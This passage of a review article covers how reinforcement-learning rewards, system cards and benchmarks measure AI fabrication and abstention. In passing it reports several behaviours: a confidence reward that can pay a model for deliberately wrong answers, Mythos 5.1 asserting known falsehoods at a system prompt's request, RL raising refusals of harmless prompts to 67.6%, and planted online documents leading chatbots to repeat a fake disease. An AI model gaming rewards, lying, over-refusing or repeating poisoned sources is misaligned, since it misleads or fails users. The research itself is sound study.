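KARL reduced wrong answers by 39 points in Llama and 20 in Qwen, and both models gave more right answers than before training. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy further, to 56.3%. Compared with that reward, KARL led to nearly 14 points fewer right answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses.

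Whether KARL beats the fixed reward depends on the model and on how much a wrong answer matters. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, Llama scores 26.0 with KARL and 23.4 with the fixed reward, but Qwen scores 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the fixed reward. On the paper's measure, which penalises heavy abstention more, KARL does better for both models. The result on biomedical questions is more convincing because the models had not trained on them. On these questions, Llama gave 19 points more right answers with KARL than with the fixed reward, and only 6 points more wrong ones.

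Part of the difference arises because KARL favors guessing at lower chances of being right than the fixed reward does. If the other seven answers in a group of eight all attempt the question, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. This leads to more right answers and more fabrications about obscure real things, but it changes nothing for invented things, because no answer in the group can be right and the advantages remain +1.73 and −0.58.

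A group without a right answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. A model that recalls a fact one time in ten will miss it in all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and KARL then rewards it for declining. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar test and notes that the result depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a reward for refusing that falls as the estimated chance of a right answer rises. It makes a further adjustment to prevent collapse.

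### Rewarding accurate confidence

In another approach, the model answers every question and states how confident it is, and software withholds answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Because the model always has to answer during training, it can't learn to stop answering.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a score for confidence to the usual reward for a right answer. The score is based on

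1 − (outcome − confidence)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it gives a founding year for Storyhouse with 90% confidence, it scores 0.19, and with 0% confidence it scores 1. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more severely.

Used alone, the confidence score can reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it reports 30% confidence, but it could score 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Che and colleagues prove that adding a reward for right answers removes this incentive if that reward has a greater weight than the confidence score.

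They tested such a reward on the same mixture that had made Qwen 2.5 1.5B stop answering. The share of questions it answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they used a probe to read the model's confidence from its hidden state, and did not test whether the model could state that confidence in words.

If asked about an invented shop, a model trained this way would still produce a fabrication, which the software would have to catch. A reply that shows the user a founding year marked "5% confident" still treats the shop as real, and Bang and colleagues would count it as a false acceptance.

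### False statements inside correct answers

A reward usually depends only on the final answer, even when the model writes a long chain of reasoning first. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) investigates what happens to false statements in that reasoning. In its example, the answer to a question is Mount Everest. The model suggests in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and answers correctly. The correct answer earns the reward, so training makes the whole text more likely, including the statement about Arizona.

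The researchers trained six open models on two sets of questions, one on general trivia and one on stories that the models had studied beforehand. They collected false statements from reasoning that led to right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question that included it as an option. They then measured how much more often the model chose the false statement after the training step that had rewarded it. As a control, they did the same with false statements the model had made about questions it never trained on.

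On average, models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often and the unrewarded ones only 0.17 points more often. Retracting a statement changed scores by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect of the reward remained after a second pass through the training questions, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point.

The effect was largest for hard questions, probably because of how GRPO computes advantages. A single right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven right answers gets only +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces false statements much more strongly when they accompany a rare right answer. This complicates using RL to improve recall of obscure facts.

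Rewarding models for falsehoods also made them less willing to reject false answers. Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other options with "none of the above", which was then the correct choice. Models chose it 7.23 points less often after the training step than before.

The test shows that a model is more likely to pick a false statement from a list, but not that it would state it to a user unprompted. However, Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the statements became more probable as text, which is closer to ordinary use. They rewarded right answers, so the size of the effect may differ under a three-way reward. The same problem could still arise, because a model might invent details about Storyhouse in its reasoning, then abstain and receive a positive advantage for the whole text.

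Grading each claim could prevent this, but it takes far more resources, and penalising retracted statements might discourage the exploration that helps with mathematics. Long factual answers also need claim-by-claim grading. *KARL* describes its method as less suited to them because its three-way reward treats an answer as simply right or wrong.

### What to expect on invented names

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment that trains a model with one of these rewards on real facts and then tests it on both invented names and matched real ones. The closest evidence comes from the hard CRAG questions and the Apertus releases, though RL was one of many changes in the latter. The effect of these rewards on the false acceptance rate therefore has to be inferred.

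The effect on invented things should be larger than the effect on obscure real ones. A model's attempts to answer a question about an invented shop are never right, so every informative group pushes the model towards abstention. Cheang and colleagues also offer a reason why their refusal training worked best on unfamiliar subjects. The hidden states behind errors about such subjects form a distinct cluster, so training can link refusals to a common pattern.

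Some fabrication will probably remain whatever the reward, partly because a model can't treat invented names differently from obscure real ones if it can't distinguish them.

Graders also make mistakes. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got none right. The rules presumably marked many right answers as wrong because of their wording, so answering rarely earned a reward. Marking wrong answers as right would be worse for invented names, because it would reward fabrication. In Song and colleagues' data, reviewers judged only 87% of a sample of the "unanswerable" problems to be truly unanswerable, so training rewarded models for refusing some solvable ones.

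Developers also reward qualities such as helpfulness, and these rewards can discourage abstention. In the *TruthRL* comparison without documents, ordinary RLHF lowered Llama's share of right answers from 32% to 21% and raised its share of wrong answers from 53% to 58%. Rewards for safety can have the opposite effect. In the 70B version of *Apertus 1.5*, refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.9% after SFT to 24.7% after RL and 67.6% after the later alignment stages. Neither change has much to do with whether a model recognises an unfamiliar name, but both alter how often it declines to answer, so the next stage of training may undo abstention learned in the previous one.

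## Released systems and cases from use

The controlled experiments with rewards mostly used small models. Companies train the assistants that people use on mixtures of rewards, which they seldom describe in detail. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Tests of released models therefore measure how much fabrication remains after reinforcement learning (RL), but not how much RL removed or caused.

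### Results from the developers

Developers usually publish a system card, a long report on a model's tests and risks, with each new model. In April 2025 OpenAI published one for o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained with RL to reason before answering. The card compared the two models with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about real people.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
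| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If both columns are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 attempted 63%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26, so by that measure the newer model was slightly worse, even though it recalled more.

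OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports hallucination rates in long answers from seven models, including o3 and several versions of GPT-5, with web browsing turned off. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on questions about general concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. All seven models did worst on the biographies. A rate near 1% on well-documented subjects is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model will describe a person who rarely appears in its training data.

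OpenAI changed the published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, within a day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the rate from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its Sol model from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on the first figures and about a fifth on the second. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of questions. The change for Astra would amount to about two answers if there were a hundred questions, but would be hard to attribute to chance if there were ten thousand.

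Anthropic's cards cover more kinds of failure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions | about 41% | 60.1% |
| Correct on SimpleQA Verified | about 46% | 70.2% |
| Honest when a question rests on a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
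| Did not hallucinate when it lacked a tool that the task needed | 26.0% | 84.8% |

The false-premise test is most similar to a question about when Storyhouse opened. Its score rose by only 4 points, while correct answers on SimpleQA Verified rose by about 24. Evidently a model can learn many more facts without getting much better at rejecting questions with false premises.

Mythos Preview improved most on requests that called for a tool it did not have. Earlier Claude models often made up a command and its result, as if they had run a program or searched a database. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. This seems easier to learn than recognising an invented name, because the conversation itself shows which tools are available.

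Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions that a model must answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, a pattern similar to o3's compared with o1. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to assert a falsehood despite having the correct information, when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) called for it and the harm seemed low. Fabrication is a different failure, in which the model lacks the fact, so a developer could reduce one without affecting the other.

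Anthropic describes hallucination in the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But none of these results is a false acceptance rate for invented names tested alongside matching real ones, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models have become better at distinguishing the two.

### A score that deducts points for wrong answers

Independent testing makes it possible to compare companies on the same questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on each major new model. It scores replies by the same three-way rule that *TruthRL* used as a training reward, so

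net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0, as does one that declines everything.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The rate leaves out every correct answer. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, and is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

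Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1. It answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but a net score of only 20. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that were wrong |
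|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also taken the lead on accuracy, soon after the test appeared in November 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as for two older Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google had increased how much its models could recall, but they gave wrong answers just as often when recall failed.

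When Fable 5.2 doesn't know an answer, it still guesses more often than it declines, but it now knows so many more answers that only about one in eight of its full answers is wrong. The published figures are rounded, so its true hallucination rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Its result also partly reflects a fallback model, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some questions to it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions when it tested the earlier Fable 5.

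Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably achieves this rate by declining to answer most of the test.

Carbon's low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that it declines too many questions, but it got at most about 65% of them right. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64, so Carbon's net score can't be higher than that. Its hallucination rate of 4% then gives the 65% limit. Compared with Fable, Carbon gives at least 13 fewer right answers per hundred questions and between 8 and 11 fewer wrong ones. It could be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least roughly 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. Many people asking about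 medicine or law would put the harm much higher. Carbon may also have missed some right answers because it never learned the facts, rather than because it declined to give them.

### Companies moving in opposite directions

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to these low rates, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. A year later, the pattern looks almost reversed.

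Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in June 2026 but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the test, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. In contrast, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

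The Astra result is the best sign from a released model that fabrication can fall a long way without a loss of recall. The number of wrong answers fell by more than 40%, which we can infer without Sol's exact accuracy because the hallucination rate nearly halved and now applies to fewer failures. Google's rate fell further, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The October 2026 revision of the test lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, but it should affect the hallucination rate less, since models seldom failed those questions.

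Better recall can't explain changes this large, because the hallucination rate counts only the replies in which recall failed. Google and OpenAI must have changed how their models respond when recall fails. Judging by the controlled experiments, penalizing wrong answers in RL would produce this change. Fine-tuning on refusals or giving the models different instructions might also produce it, and the scores don't show which of these methods the companies used.

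Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the net score was on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Leakage would have made the public score higher.

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a real answer, so the test measures fabrication about obscure facts. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstain on rare things also tend to abstain on invented ones, so Carbon and Argon should do well with a name like Storyhouse. This prediction would be easy to check.

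### Three turns of conversation, with sources

Short factual questions are about the easiest kind for a model to decline. *HalluHard*, from February 2026, tests work closer to a research assistant's. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

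A judging system then picks out individual claims, finds the sources cited for them and reads the full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Checking only that the source exists would miss one example, in which a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

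For programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. One request is for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. If the model can recall only three, inventing two is the easiest way to comply.

The table gives hallucination rates for the best model from each of two companies.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search |
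|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The lowest hallucination rate was about 30%, for Opus 4.5 with search. Without search, its rate was 60%. This doesn't mean that 60% of what it said was false, because a true claim with a wrong citation counts as hallucinated. The rate also averages shares of claims with shares of whole programming replies, and a single bad function call makes a whole reply count as hallucinated. Opus 4.5 is now several releases old.

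On research questions, the share of Opus's claims that cited a source the judge couldn't confirm fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it. Content failures, where the source didn't support what the model said, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, unconfirmed sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search therefore removes most invented references but leaves many invented details about real ones. One plausible reason is that titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the papers, often in PDFs that the models couldn't open.

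The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether references were right and 87.9% of the time on content. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts. These figures are based on only about 120 claims from ten replies.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. Hallucination rose over the conversation in subjects that needed citations but fell in programming, probably because users' programming requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A test of only the first reply will miss both effects.

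GPT-5.2 hallucinated less with reasoning. On the legal questions, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting and 25.7% at the highest, although the middle setting did worse than the low one. In a separate set of short questions, the reasoning version also abstained more, especially on obscure topics. DeepSeek's reasoning model tended to abstain less than the ordinary version, and in the long conversations it hallucinated about as much. *AbstentionBench* had found that training models to reason reduces abstention on average. These results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how the company trains the model.

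*MonperrusBench*, also from February 2026, reports much better results. It tests models on the biography of one researcher, Martin Monperrus, and several leading models made no errors. The two benchmarks don't really conflict, because an academic leaves an extensive public record and one life contains far fewer facts than thousands of papers. A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence, since a model that got 5% of such questions wrong would still answer 20 of them without an error about a third of the time. This kind of test is attractive because the person who writes the questions knows the answers.

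### A made-up detail in a patient's notes

In all of these tests the user asks directly about something that may not exist, but in practice it may be mentioned within a request about something else. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. They wrote 300 patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

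On average the models failed 66% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and the worst results were above 80%. When the researchers added a prompt warning against this kind of error, the average fell to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Making the models always choose the most probable next piece of text made no significant difference, as we would expect if describing the detail was already the most probable response.

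The warning removed a third of the failures on average, and more than half of GPT-4o's, without further training. The models could evidently often detect that something was wrong, but responded as if nothing were wrong unless they were told to be careful. Small models show a similar gap between judging whether a thing is real and describing it.

Every description contained an invented detail, so the study can't show how often the warning would make a model doubt a rare but real test, which would also matter to a doctor. The models also predate the large changes in abstention during 2026, so the results don't establish whether Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2 would fail at these rates.

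In a study in Lille, in northern France, 44% of junior doctors trusted a model's diagnosis of a disease that does not exist. This figure does not measure how often models make such diagnoses, but it suggests that medical training is only a partial safeguard, and that even a fairly low rate of fabrication could mislead people who have reason to know better.

### A made-up disease with papers about it

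Swedish researchers invented a disease, reported under the name "bixonimania", and put documents describing it online. Chatbots then repeated the false information to users as medical fact.

This failure has a different cause from that of a model describing an invented disease in a patient's notes, though the two look alike. Before the documents about bixonimania existed, a model had nothing to recall about the disease, and any description would have been a fabrication. Once they existed, a model could give a description that matched them, and its mistake was treating them as reliable.

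How the model came across the documents matters too. If it found them through a web search, its answer agreed with its source, so it was factually wrong but not a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definitions. If the documents were in its training text, the name would be familiar. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that mark a name as known could then switch off the model's default of declining to answer, as they do for Michael Jordan.

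Training a model to abstain when it can't recall something would not help in either situation, because the model has something to recall or to read. Reinforcement learning might even make the problem worse. If the grader checks answers by searching the web and finds the same documents, it will mark a description of bixonimania as right and an expression of doubt as wrong.

The model needs to routinely check where claims come from. A real disease would normally appear in textbooks, clinical guidelines and reports from unconnected hospitals. If a disease appears only in a couple of recent papers by the same people, the model should warn the user, however confidently those papers describe it. RL could presumably train this by rewarding a model for identifying planted documents during a search, but that would be a different experiment from those that penalise wrong answers to trivia questions.

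We also can't learn from an episode like this how often models fail. The replies that spread are the ones that went wrong, and nobody counts the conversations in which a model replied that it could find no reliable evidence of the disease. To get a rate, a tester would have to ask each model the same question many times, with and without search, and note whether its training text ended before the documents appeared. A model that described bixonimania with search turned on could be repeating the documents, but one that described it with search turned off, and whose training text ended before they appeared, would be fabricating.

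The name "bixonimania" is now of little use for testing fabrication, because models can learn from news reports that researchers made it up.
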